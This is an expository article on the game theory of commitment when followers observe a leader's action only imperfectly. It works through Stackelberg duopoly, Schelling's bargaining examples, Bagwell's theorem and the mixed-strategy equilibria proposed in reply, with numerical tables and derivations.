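# The value of commitment when observers see it imperfectly

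## Why moving first can pay, and what it requires

In game theory, a commitment is an action or policy that a player fixes before others act and cannot change later. The player who acts first is the leader, and the player who acts after receiving some information about that action is the follower. A commitment only removes options from the leader, but the leader can still gain from it because the follower adjusts to the leader's action. The value of commitment is the leader's equilibrium payoff when moving first minus the leader's equilibrium payoff when both players move simultaneously.

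Most models of commitment assume that the follower sees the leader's action perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) separated this assumption from that of moving first, and showed that even a slight error in what the follower sees removes the first mover's advantage, at least when players do not randomize. The distinction affects whether two players who meet only once can cooperate by binding themselves in advance, and whether an agent gains from a fixed disposition when someone else predicts its choice, as in Newcomb's problem. It also matters for AI agents. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) builds on research in which computer agents use conditional commitments to overcome failures of cooperation, but that research assumes that the agents are transparent to each other.

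### How fewer options can help

Someone who decides alone never loses by having more options, if we ignore the effort of choosing. In a game, however, an extra option can hurt the player who has it. Osborne (2017) illustrates this with an example of market entry in *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides on applied game theory. A challenger decides whether to enter a market, and if it does, the incumbent either fights or acquiesces. Staying out gives the challenger 1 and the incumbent 2. Entry followed by acquiescence gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1. Once the challenger is in, the incumbent does best to acquiesce; the challenger knows this and enters. If the incumbent could not acquiesce, and a fight would leave the challenger with less than 1, the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1.

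The classic case is a market with two sellers, which the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analyzed in a 1934 book, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. MobLab, a maker of teaching software, gives a numerical example. When both firms choose at the same time, each makes 40 units, the price is $70 and each earns 1,600. When one firm commits to 60 units and the other sees this before choosing, the second firm makes only 30, the price is $60, the leader earns 1,800 and the follower earns 900.

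These figures fit a market where the price is 150 minus total output and each unit costs 30 to make. A firm whose rival makes *q* units then earns most by making 60 − *q*/2, so it cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the rival adds. If the firms choose simultaneously, 40 and 40 is the only pair of outputs at which neither wants to change. A leader that makes *q* units knows the follower will make 60 − *q*/2, so the leader's profit is *q*(60 − *q*/2), which is highest at *q* = 60.

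If the leader makes 60 units but the follower never finds out and makes its usual 40, the price drops to $50 and the leader earns 1,200, less than the 1,600 it would have earned without trying to lead. If instead the leader could quietly revise its output after the follower had settled on 30, it would cut back to 45 units and earn 2,025. But a follower who expected this would not settle on 30. The model also takes as given which firm leads. Stackelberg expected the firm in the weaker position to keep trying for the lead. If both firms commit to 60 units, the price falls to the cost of production and neither earns anything.

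### Schelling's two conditions

The American economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea well beyond markets. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but saying "I won't go higher" is not convincing. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller understands this, she can only sell at $16,000 or not sell.

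Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, summarize Schelling's two requirements for such a move. The commitment must be irreversible, and the committed player must communicate it reliably to the other side.

The bet can fail on either count. Schelling notes that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. The commitment would then be reversible, at a price. Betting with many people would help, since the seller would have to reach all of them. To show how communication can fail, Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they have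 made irreversible commitments that are incompatible, and there is no sale.

Schelling thought that communication was often a matter of degree. Some evidence of a commitment reaches the other side directly, and some through newspapers or hearsay. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which reprints the essay, Schelling adds that words alone are rarely enough. For example, a person can show that a gun is loaded, but cannot prove it just by saying so.

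### A small example

This is easier to check in a game with two actions per player. The payoffs below come from *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016), a worked demonstration of Bagwell's argument. S stands for Stackelberg and C for Augustin Cournot, the French economist whose 1838 theory of duopoly corresponds to simultaneous choice. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

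| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

For the leader, S can represent a large output and C a moderate one. For the follower, S means giving way and C means standing firm. The leader always prefers that the follower give way.

A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular action by the other player. The follower's best response to S is S, which gives it 2 rather than 1, and its best response to C is C, which gives it 4 rather than 3. The leader's best response is C in both cases. C gives it 6 rather than 5 against S, and 4 rather than 3 against C, so C strictly dominates S for the leader.

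When the players move simultaneously, then, the leader plays C. The follower can work this out and plays C too, so each gets 4. This pair of actions is a *Nash equilibrium*. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines this as a prediction in which each player's strategy maximizes that player's expected payoff, given the strategies predicted for everyone else. It is also a *strict equilibrium*, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off. Here either player would drop from 4 to 3.

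When the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the follower's strategy is a plan for responding to each of the leader's two possible moves. There are four such plans: always play S, always play C, copy the leader, or do the opposite. Against a follower who copies, the leader gets 5 by playing S and 4 by playing C, and so commits to S. This is the Stackelberg outcome, and the value of commitment is 5 − 4 = 1. The follower gets 2, down from 4 before.

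Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose the follower plans to play C no matter what the leader does. The leader then does best with C, because S would bring only 3, and the follower has no reason to change a plan that earns it 4. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game with observed moves as well. But the plan includes a threat to answer S with C, which would give the follower 1 instead of 2 if the leader actually played S. *Subgame perfection* rules out such plans by requiring best responses at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Copying the leader's move is the only plan that meets this standard, and the leader's best response to it is S.

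Osborne (2018) states in another set of slides from *ECO2030* that every subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and that every finite game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium. The economist Eric Maskin, in praise printed on the publisher's page for Stackelberg's book, says the duopoly model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years.

However, the equilibrium with an observed commitment is not strict. When the leader plays S, a follower who copies and a follower who always plays S both get 2. The two plans differ only in the follower's response to C, which the leader never plays.

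All of these are *pure strategies*, plans that fix one action in each situation. A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions with set probabilities. Suppose that the leader plays S with probability *q* and the follower learns nothing about which action resulted. On average, the follower gets 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − *q*, from playing S itself and *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, from playing C. These are equal when *q* is one half, so the follower wants to give way by playing S only if it thinks that the leader is more likely to have played S than C.

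The same table shows why Schelling could describe commitment without mentioning who moves first. In his account, a player commits by visibly and irreversibly lowering some of their own payoffs. Suppose the leader arranges to pay a fine of 2 for playing C. The leader's payoffs from C fall from 6 and 4 to 4 and 2, which makes S the dominant action. A follower who knows about the fine plays S, even if both players move at the same time. The leader ends up with 5 instead of 4, even though the fine only lowered the leader's payoffs in the table.

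The fine has to be big enough to offset the leader's gain of exactly 1 from switching from S to C. With a fine of one half, C would still be the better choice, and the leader would finish with 3.5. *Commitment Tactics* (2009), a chapter on bargaining, deals with a related kind of partial commitment, which a player can revoke, though doing so can be costly.

### Bound, seen to be bound, and believed

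Discussions of commitment often conflate several requirements. One is that the leader must be bound, meaning that it can no longer play C or no longer wants to. Suppose it has only announced S. If the follower gives way, the leader can switch to C and get 6 instead of 5. The follower foresees the switch and plays C, and both are back at 4. An incumbent firm that merely promises to meet any entrant with low prices has the same problem. It can do better by investing in cheaper production, because low prices will then be in its interest when the entrant arrives. This works only if the entrant can observe the investment.

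For commitment to pay, the follower must learn of it. A leader that secretly commits to S faces a follower who still expects C and plays C. The leader then gets 3, less than the 4 it would have had without committing. Moving first does not help by itself. Open Yale Courses' *Backward induction* (2008), the overview of a lecture on the duopoly model, attributes the first-mover advantage to commitment and information rather than timing, and adds that many games have no such advantage. Schelling points out that in games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, moving first can never help a rational player with full information against an equally rational opponent.

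It also matters whether the follower has to observe an action or a plan. An output of 60 units is an action, and in principle someone can count the units. A policy such as "I will cooperate if you will" is a plan for situations that may never arise, and a single action reveals only part of it. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* considers, among other cases, computer programs that read each other's code before they play, and argues that no game has perfectly observable strategies.

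When observation is imperfect, the follower sees a *signal*, s or c, instead of the action itself. The *error rate*, ε, is the probability that the signal is wrong. At ε = 0 the follower in effect sees the action, and at ε = 1/2 the signal carries no information, so the players might as well move simultaneously. Turocy starts with a signal that is right 99 times in 100 (ε = 0.01). If the follower copied this signal, the leader would expect 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 3 = 4.98 from playing S and 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 4.02 from playing C. The expected payoff from S would be only 0.02 lower than under perfect observation.

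That calculation assumes that the follower believes the signal, which depends on the follower's prior belief as well as the error rate. A follower who initially thinks S and C equally likely will be 99% sure that the leader played S after seeing s, and will give way. One who initially gave S only a 1% chance will think s equally likely to be correct or mistaken, and will be indifferent between its two replies. A follower who was certain of C from the start will treat any s as an error and play C, so a leader who has in fact committed to S will get 3.

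## Bagwell's result: any error removes the advantage

In an equilibrium, each player correctly predicts the other's strategy, so the follower's prior belief about the leader must match what the leader actually plans to do. If the leader's strategy is to play S for certain, the follower is already sure of S when the signal arrives, and a signal that is sometimes wrong gives it no reason to change its mind. Bagwell showed that the Stackelberg outcome of games like the running example therefore cannot be a pure-strategy equilibrium, however rare the errors are.

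### The theorem and its proof

Two players, a leader and a follower, each have a finite number of actions. In the simultaneous-move game, their two actions determine both payoffs. In the noisy leader game, the leader acts first, and the follower then receives one of a finite number of signals, with probabilities that depend on the leader's action. A pure strategy for the follower now assigns one action to each signal. Payoffs still depend only on the two actions, so the signal matters only for what the follower can learn from it.

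The theorem needs two conditions. The noise must have full support, meaning that every signal can occur after every action. The follower must also have a single best response to each of the leader's actions, a condition that Huck and Müller state in a footnote. The pure-strategy equilibria of the noisy leader game are then exactly those of the simultaneous-move game. In each, the leader plays some action *a*, the follower answers every signal with the same action *b*, and *a* and *b* are best responses to each other.

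The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose the leader plays *a* in a pure equilibrium. The follower predicts this correctly. What it expects from a plan is the average of what its replies earn against *a*, weighted by how likely each signal is after *a*.
2. All these weights are positive. If the plan answered even one signal with something other than the best response to *a*, the follower could raise its average by changing that one reply. So the plan answers every signal with the best response to *a*, which is *b*.
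3. Now let the leader consider another action, *x*. Switching to *x* changes the probabilities of the signals, but every signal brings the same reply. The leader therefore gets exactly what *x* earns against *b* when both move simultaneously, and it stays with *a* only if *a* is a best response to *b*.
4. So *a* and *b* are best responses to each other, which makes them an equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game.

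The converse is easy to prove. Suppose *a* and *b* are best responses to each other and the follower plans to answer every signal with *b*. Then the leader cannot gain by switching from *a*, and the follower cannot gain by changing any of its replies.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain the second step through the signal's value to the follower. They suppose that chance determines whether the follower receives a signal, and that the leader does not know whether the follower received one. In any pure equilibrium, the follower takes the same action and earns the same payoff with or without the signal. The signal is therefore worth nothing to the follower, so the leader cannot use it to influence what the follower does.

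The condition that the follower has a single best response to each action rules out ties. Suppose that in the running example the follower got 2 instead of 1 for answering S with C. It would then be indifferent between its two replies to S, so it would lose nothing by copying the signal. Against a follower who copies, the leader expects 5 − 2ε from S and 4 + 2ε from C, so the leader would commit to S if ε was below one quarter. Commitment would again benefit the leader in a pure equilibrium, but only because two of the follower's payoffs were equal.

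In some games, the leader can still get its preferred outcome when observation is noisy. Suppose two colleagues want to have lunch together but prefer different restaurants. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium when they choose simultaneously, and both remain equilibria when one chooses first and the other gets an unreliable report of that choice. The leader may still get its preferred restaurant, but it loses the assurance that perfect observation would give, because meeting at the other restaurant is now also an equilibrium.

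### A 1% error rate in the running example

With ε = 0.01, the follower's four plans give the following expected payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Always S | Copy the signal | Do the opposite | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 4.98, 1.99 | 3.02, 1.01 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4.02, 3.99 | 5.98, 3.01 | 4, 4 |

In the pair of strategies that looks most like the Stackelberg outcome, the leader plays S and the follower copies the signal. The leader has no reason to switch, since C would bring it 4.02 instead of 4.98. But the follower gets 1.99, and it could get 2 by always playing S. The difference arises because the signal is c one time in a hundred when the leader plays S. A follower who copies that signal plays C and gets 1 rather than 2.

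So the follower stops copying and always plays S. The leader can then play C and collect 6. Against C, the follower does best by always playing C, which gives it 4. The leader would now drop from 4 to 3 by returning to S, and the follower would drop from 4 to 3.99 by copying, its best alternative. The leader playing C and the follower always playing C is therefore a strict equilibrium.

The equilibrium in which both players choose C is also the only pure one. The follower's best plan is to play S whatever it observes if the leader plays S, and C whatever it observes if the leader plays C. The leader does better with C against either plan. Turocy used software that finds every equilibrium of a two-player game and found three at this error rate, the other two of which are mixed.

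The same reasoning applies to the earlier duopoly. A follower who is sure that the leader has made 60 units makes 30, whatever output it imperfectly observes. The leader would then do better by making 45 units, so 60 and 30 cannot be an equilibrium. The only remaining equilibrium is for each firm to make 40 units.

### Why a more accurate signal does not help

The proof uses the fact that each signal has positive probability, but not the size of that probability. The leader's payoff in a pure equilibrium of the running example is therefore 4 at every positive error rate up to one half, even one in a billion. At ε = 0, if we require subgame perfection, the payoff jumps to 5 and the value of commitment jumps from 0 to 1.

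When the leader plays S, the follower gains exactly ε by always playing S instead of copying the signal. The jump occurs because the two strategies tie at ε = 0, where subgame perfection selects copying. At any positive ε, copying cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium in which the leader plays S, because the follower would do better by always playing S. A more accurate signal makes this gain smaller but doesn't remove it. Once the follower ignores the signal, the leader gains 1 by switching from S to C, whatever the error rate.

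If players tolerated losses of 0.01, the leader playing S and the follower copying would be stable at ε = 0.01. The result thus depends on the follower caring about very small losses. But the problem also arises in games with several leaders and followers, where Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that pure subgame perfect equilibria may not survive arbitrarily small noise.

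Noise also restores the follower's plan of always playing C, which subgame perfection ruled out under perfect observation. The follower now sees only the signal s, not S itself. If it expects C, it concludes that the signal is wrong and plays C, its best response to that belief. Kim points out in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* that a slight noise thus allows the follower to commit to C.

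Stricter tests of equilibrium do not help here. One of them, *sequential equilibrium*, requires every reply to be a best response to beliefs that fit the players' strategies, even at points those strategies never reach. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, remark that it rules out no equilibria in Bagwell's model. With full-support noise, both signals occur in every equilibrium, so there are no unreached points where the test could do so.

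### What each assumption does

The theorem applies only if the follower has correct expectations about the leader's strategy. The follower might form them by working through the payoffs, since C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, or through long experience with leaders in the same position. A signal that was right 99 times in 100 would be useful to a follower who had no idea what to expect from the leader.

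The restriction to pure strategies turns these correct expectations into certainty. A follower who correctly predicts a mixed strategy knows only the probabilities, so it can still learn something from a signal about what the leader actually did. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens based their reply to Bagwell, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), on this point.

With full-support noise, even a contrary signal is consistent with the action the follower expects. Suppose instead that errors only go one way: S always produces the signal s, while C produces c 99% of the time and s otherwise. Then c proves that the leader played C. If the follower expects S and is right, it never sees c, so planning to answer c with C doesn't lower its payoff. Given that plan, the leader gets 5 from S and 4.02 from C, so the Stackelberg outcome is a pure equilibrium again. The simultaneous-move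 outcome remains one too.

Even a signal that can rule out some actions does not always preserve the leader's advantage. Giovanni Maggi (1999) studied firms that can choose any quantity, where the follower's reading always falls within a certain band around the true output. Greinecker and colleagues explain why the leader still makes the Cournot quantity in every pure equilibrium. If the leader moves its output slightly toward that quantity, the band moves only slightly, and readings at its edges are very unlikely. The follower's reply therefore hardly changes, while the leader's profit rises. Greinecker and colleagues add that some of the follower's replies in such an equilibrium may not be best responses to any output that could have produced the reading. Once they exclude such replies and make the band narrow enough, the leader gets nearly its full Stackelberg profit in every remaining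 equilibrium, but none of these is pure.

The theorem also holds when the commitment is a plan covering many actions. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) consider an incumbent firm that may be able to bind itself in advance to a plan for a series of markets, fighting entry in some and tolerating it in others. Potential entrants see a signal of the plan with a small error, and any plan can be mistaken for any other. In a pure equilibrium, their beliefs about the plan do not depend on the signal.

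Bagwell's follower also gets its signal for free. The theorem does not require this, but the result is more striking because the follower disregards information it already has. John Morgan and Felix Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that a small cost of observation also removes the value of commitment in many standard games.

The leader has no private information, so the follower already knows the leader's payoffs. Maggi's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* drops this assumption. Finally, the players meet only once. A leader who switches from S to C when the follower has stopped paying attention gains 1 and never again meets that follower or anyone who has heard about the switch.

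### Would anyone ignore a signal that is 99% reliable?

Most people would find it strange to disregard such a signal. Kim gives the example of a worker whose output matches the worker's effort 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise comes out one unit too low. If the employer sees an output one unit below the worker's equilibrium effort, then according to the usual theory the employer must remain certain that the worker made that effort and had bad luck. Kim thinks it would be more reasonable to suspect the worker of making less effort.

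Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when each reaction is right. Suppose that the follower initially gives S the probability *p*. After the signal c, the probability that the leader played S is

*p*ε / (*p*ε + (1 − *p*)(1 − ε)).

If *p* is 1, the second term in the denominator is zero, so the result is 1 for every positive ε. The follower must then treat the signal as an error, however unlikely errors are.

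Suppose the prior probability that a leader plays S is slightly below 1, at 99.9%. Out of 100,000 leaders, 99,900 then play S and 100 play C. With a 1% error rate, the S players produce 999 false c signals and the C players produce 99 correct ones. Someone who sees c is therefore still about 91% likely to be facing a leader who played S. The table gives this probability for other priors and for a much better signal.

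| Prior probability of S | After signal c, ε = 1% | After signal c, ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.1% |

The follower gives way only when it thinks S is more likely than C. If it starts out 99.9% sure that the leader chose S, it ignores a c signal when the error rate is 1% but acts on it when the error rate is 0.01%.

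Compare copying the signal with always playing S. Copying loses the follower 1 when the leader played S and the signal is wrong, which happens with probability *p*ε. It gains the follower 1 when the leader played C and the signal is right, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − ε). The expected net gain from copying is therefore (1 − *p*) − ε. So a follower who leans toward S should copy the signal exactly when the probability it assigns to the leader having played C, 1 − *p*, is greater than the error rate ε.

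The objection is therefore right about almost any real observer. Someone with a 2% doubt should act on a signal that is wrong 1% of the time, and for any fixed doubt above zero, a sufficiently accurate signal is worth following. In a pure equilibrium, however, the doubt is exactly zero, so the observer ignores a signal with any chance of error.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's main criticism is that the theory treats what a player expects in equilibrium as if the player had observed it. They argue that hardly anyone is that certain about another person's behavior, since people may be unsure whether the other side is rational, what it wants or what it believes. They conclude that the follower will usually have some use for the signal, so commitment can still be valuable.

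This is a good reason not to treat Bagwell's theorem as a forecast of what people will do. But if leaders played S every time, followers who kept track of them would become more and more confident that they would play S, until their doubt fell below the error rate and they were better off ignoring the signal. Leaders would then have a reason to switch to C. Commitment therefore keeps its value only if something sustains the doubt, such as leaders who randomize or who differ from one another.

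Kim instead changes the rule for forming beliefs, so that a player has to apply Bayes' rule only if the signal was reasonably likely given the equilibrium action. After a signal whose probability falls below some threshold, the player may believe anything. The follower can then conclude from an unexpected c that the leader played C, and the leader's advantage returns in Bagwell's example as long as ε is below the threshold. Kim cites experiments in which people depart from Bayes' rule after very unlikely events, so the proposal may describe real behavior better. But the advantage need not return. Kim finds that the simultaneous-move outcome is still an equilibrium under the new rule, because the follower may also keep its original belief.

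### What Bagwell claimed

Bagwell first circulated the result in November 1992 as a Northwestern University discussion paper. The result holds only for pure strategies, but Bagwell does not mention this in the abstract of either that paper or the 1995 article.

According to Huck and Müller, Bagwell emphasized pure equilibria but also derived the mixed equilibria of his example. Turocy reports that Bagwell noted one in which the leader plays S with probability close to 1 when errors are rare enough. So Bagwell knew the advantage could survive in a mixed equilibrium, at least in this example.

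Van Damme and Hurkens wrote that game theorists had not offered a good reason to set the mixed equilibria aside. Adolph and Wolfstetter pointed out that the pure equilibrium is strict, whereas a player who randomizes must be indifferent between the actions they mix. Common methods for choosing among equilibria therefore tend to favor the pure one.

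## The reply from mixed strategies

A follower who expects S should act on a signal of C only if the probability they gave C beforehand is higher than the error rate. The leader can create that much doubt by usually playing S but sometimes playing C. In the resulting equilibrium, which Van Damme and Hurkens called the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader keeps nearly all of the first mover's advantage when errors are rare.

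### Deriving the equilibrium

In the running example, the two players use these strategies:

- The leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε.
- After the signal s, the follower plays S.
- After the signal c, the follower plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), and otherwise C.

At an error rate of 1%, the leader therefore plays S 99% of the time, and the follower gives way after about 49% of c signals. The leader in effect chooses its action by lottery, but it is still bound by the result. The follower knows the odds but not which action was drawn.

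We need to check that each player is indifferent between the actions it mixes.

The follower randomizes after the signal c. That signal occurs when the leader plays S and the signal is wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)ε, or when the leader plays C and the signal is right, which has probability ε(1 − ε). These probabilities are equal, so after c the follower thinks S and C equally likely and expects a payoff of 2.5 from either reply. After s, the odds that the leader played S are 9,801 to 1 at a 1% error rate, so the follower is not indifferent.

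For the leader, let β be the probability that the follower gives way after c. If the leader plays S, the follower gives way with probability (1 − ε) + εβ, and the leader expects 3 plus twice that probability. If the leader plays C, the follower gives way with probability ε + (1 − ε)β, and the leader expects 4 plus twice that. The two payoffs are equal when

(1 − 2ε)(1 − β) = 1/2,

which gives β = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). Substituting this into either payoff shows that the leader expects 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

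| Error rate | Leader plays S | Follower gives way after c | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 49.9% | 4.999 |
| 1% | 99% | 49.0% | 4.990 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.875 |
| 20% | 80% | 16.7% | 4.667 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.5 |

The leader's payoff now approaches 5 smoothly as errors become rarer. At a 1% error rate, both players play S about 98.5% of the time. The leader does slightly better than the 4.98 it would get by playing S against a follower who always copied the signal, because this follower ignores about half of the false c signals. The follower gets 2 + ε, slightly more than in the Stackelberg outcome, because the leader sometimes plays C.

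The value of commitment still drops abruptly, but at an error rate of 25% instead of at zero. At 25%, commitment is worth 0.5 to the leader in this equilibrium, half its value under perfect observation. Above 25%, the only equilibrium left is for both players to choose C, and commitment is worth nothing.

### What the follower's reply must depend on

*Responsiveness* is the probability that the follower gives way if the leader commits, minus the probability that it gives way if the leader does not. In the running example, committing costs the leader 1, whichever reply it gets, and a favorable reply is worth 2 to it. Committing thus pays if it raises the chance of a favorable reply by more than one half. For the leader to be willing to randomize, the increase must be exactly one half:

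responsiveness = cost of committing / gain from the favorable reply.

The error rate does not appear in this formula. At an error rate of 1%, the follower gives way 99.5% of the time when the leader plays S and 49.5% of the time when it plays C. At 25%, the figures are 75% and 25%. The difference is one half in both cases. With a very accurate signal, the follower has to ignore many c signals, or it would respond too strongly and the leader would always commit. At 25%, it copies the signal, and the errors alone reduce the difference to one half.

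This also explains the limit of 25%. A follower who copies the signal has a responsiveness of 1 − 2ε, the highest the signal allows. Above an error rate of 25%, this is less than one half, and the leader is better off playing C. If committing lowered the leader's payoff by 1.8 instead of 1, responsiveness would have to reach 0.9, and the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium would disappear above an error rate of 5%. Noise therefore does more harm when the leader gives up more by committing, relative to what commitment brings. The simple ratio only applies if committing lowers the leader's payoff by the same amount whichever reply follows; otherwise, the required responsiveness also depends on how often the follower gives way overall.

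The mixed equilibria depend only on these ratios, so games with quite different payoffs can share them. Huck and Müller derive the probabilities given above for a game that pays in German marks, where committing costs the leader 1.60 and a favorable reply is worth 3.20. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, derive the same probabilities for a game where committing lowers the leader's payoff by 1 and a favorable reply raises it by 2. In both games, as in the running example, the follower loses as much by standing firm against S as by giving way to C.

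How often the leader must play C depends on the follower's payoffs, not its own. In the running example, the follower loses 1 by giving way to C, because it gets 3 instead of 4. If it lost 3 instead, a much smaller chance that the leader had played C would be enough to make it act on a c signal. With a 1% error rate, the leader would then play C only about 0.34% of the time.

The leader must sometimes fail to commit, or the signal would give the follower no information. Even so, the signal is worth nothing to the follower in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, since it would get the same 2 + ε by always playing S. The leader plays C just often enough that the follower loses nothing by responding to the signal, and that response makes commitment worthwhile for the leader. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that commitment has value whenever the signal does, and the example shows that it can also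 have value when the signal has none.

### All three equilibria

At any error rate above zero and below 25%, the running example has one more mixed equilibrium, in which the leader rarely commits, playing S with probability ε. The follower always plays C after c, and after s it plays S with probability 1/(2 − 4ε), or about 51% at a 1% error rate. The follower is now undecided after s, because a true report of a rare S and a false report of a common C are equally likely. Responsiveness is again one half. The leader gets 4 + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 4.01 at a 1% error rate, so this equilibrium approaches the simultaneous-move outcome as errors become rare. Huck and Müller call it the noisy Cournot equilibrium.

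The game has no other equilibria. If the leader plays one action for certain, Bagwell's argument applies. If the leader randomizes, responsiveness must be one half, and below an error rate of 25% this requires the follower to randomize after one of the signals. The follower cannot be indifferent after both, because S is always more likely to have been played after s than after c. That leaves one equilibrium in which the follower is indifferent after c and one in which it is indifferent after s.

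After finding these three equilibria by computer at an error rate of 1%, Turocy repeated the calculation for signals that were right from 99% down to 1% of the time, and plotted how often the leader plays S in each. The equilibrium with frequent commitment exists when the signal is right at least 75% or at most 25% of the time. A signal that is usually wrong is just as useful as one that is usually right if the follower knows it is usually wrong and reads it in reverse.

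Turocy's plot has a gap that he expected to surprise game theorists. Just above 75% accuracy, the leader plays S about three quarters of the time in one mixed equilibrium and about one quarter of the time in the other. Just below 75%, neither equilibrium exists. Because the payoffs change smoothly with the signal's accuracy, one would expect the two to meet before disappearing, and they do, but only at exactly 75%. At that point the follower copies the signal and the leader gets 4.5 from either action, so the leader can play S with any probability from one quarter to three quarters. Turocy's method listed only the two ends of this range, and he used another option in the software to confirm that they belong to one connected set of equilibria.

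### Other games and more players

The result extends beyond the running example. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that the games Bagwell analyzed always have a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. Huck and Müller write that this holds under certain regularity assumptions, and that the mixed equilibrium's outcome converges to the Stackelberg outcome as the noise goes to zero.

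Güth and colleagues extended this to games with any number of leaders and followers, but with a weaker guarantee. At least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise. Bhaskar (2005), in *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment*, calls such an outcome *accessible*. A game with one leader, one follower and no ties usually has only one subgame perfect outcome, so that outcome is accessible. A game with several leaders can have several subgame perfect outcomes, and the theorem does not ensure that all of them are accessible.

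Bagwell's theorem also changes with more players. Huck and Müller report that simultaneous-move equilibria in which the leaders play pure strategies remain equilibria under noise, but that noise can also allow other outcomes. For example, two followers may need to coordinate and have two ways of doing so. Even if they already know what the leader did, they can use a signal they both see to choose between the two. The leader's action then affects their behavior through the signal, although neither follower learns anything from it. This cannot happen with a single follower who has a single best response.

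The result of Güth and colleagues depends on *generic* payoffs, meaning payoffs without exact coincidences that almost any small change would remove. Some economic situations produce such coincidences systematically. In *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, Bhaskar (2009) considers games in which the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier, who sets the price, before acting. In these games, no mixed equilibrium under noise comes close to the outcome under perfect observation.

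A leader who randomizes must be indifferent between acting and not acting. In the running example, nobody else can change that indifference. But a supplier who profits from each sale would rather cut the price slightly to make the sale certain, so the leader can remain indifferent only if the supplier earns nothing. When the leader commits for certain under perfect observation, the supplier earns a positive profit, so the mixed outcome does not converge to that one however small the noise becomes. This matters wherever someone sells the means of commitment, because a mixed equilibrium requires that the leader sometimes not commit, and the seller has an interest in preventing that.

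### Why would an indifferent player mix in the right proportions?

After the signal c, the follower in the running example does equally well whatever it plays, so it gains nothing by giving way 49% of the time rather than 20% or 80%. The equilibrium requires 49% because that makes the leader indifferent between C and S. The leader would always play C if the follower gave way more often, and always play S if it gave way less often. If the leader always played S, the follower would do better to ignore the signal.

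The game theorist John Harsanyi gave the standard answer in 1973. Suppose there are many possible followers, whose payoffs differ slightly in ways the leader cannot see. After c, those who find giving way slightly more attractive do so, and the others stand firm. Suppose also that committing is slightly harder for some leaders than for others, and that the 1% who find it hardest play C. Nobody randomizes, and almost everyone has a definite best action, but each side faces the same odds as in the mixed equilibrium. Incentives also explain the proportions, because if more than 99% of leaders committed, followers would have more reason to give way after c, and leaders would gain less from committing.

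This makes the mixing much easier to understand, but it requires that people really do differ in these small ways. It doesn't show that players will reach this equilibrium, because the one where both play C survives slight differences in payoffs equally well.

The exact proportions also matter less than the objection suggests. If the follower gives way after fewer than 49% of c signals, the leader plays S and still gets at least 4.98, while the follower loses at most 0.01. Giving way too often is a more serious error. If the follower gives way after 60% of c signals, every leader does better by playing C, and leaders who notice this will stop committing.

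### A weak equilibrium against a strict one

The other main objection is that the equilibrium in which both players choose C is strict, while every mixed equilibrium is weak. The players also cannot choose the equilibrium that is better for both, because they prefer different ones. At a 1% error rate, the leader gets 4.99 in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium and 4 in the pure one, while the follower gets 2.01 in the first and 4 in the second.

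Van Damme and Hurkens gave several arguments that perfectly rational players would regard the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium as the obvious one to play. They also proposed a formal theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. The theory combines elements of Harsanyi's 1995 work with elements of a 1988 book in which Harsanyi and the German economist Reinhard Selten tried to identify a single rational solution for every game.

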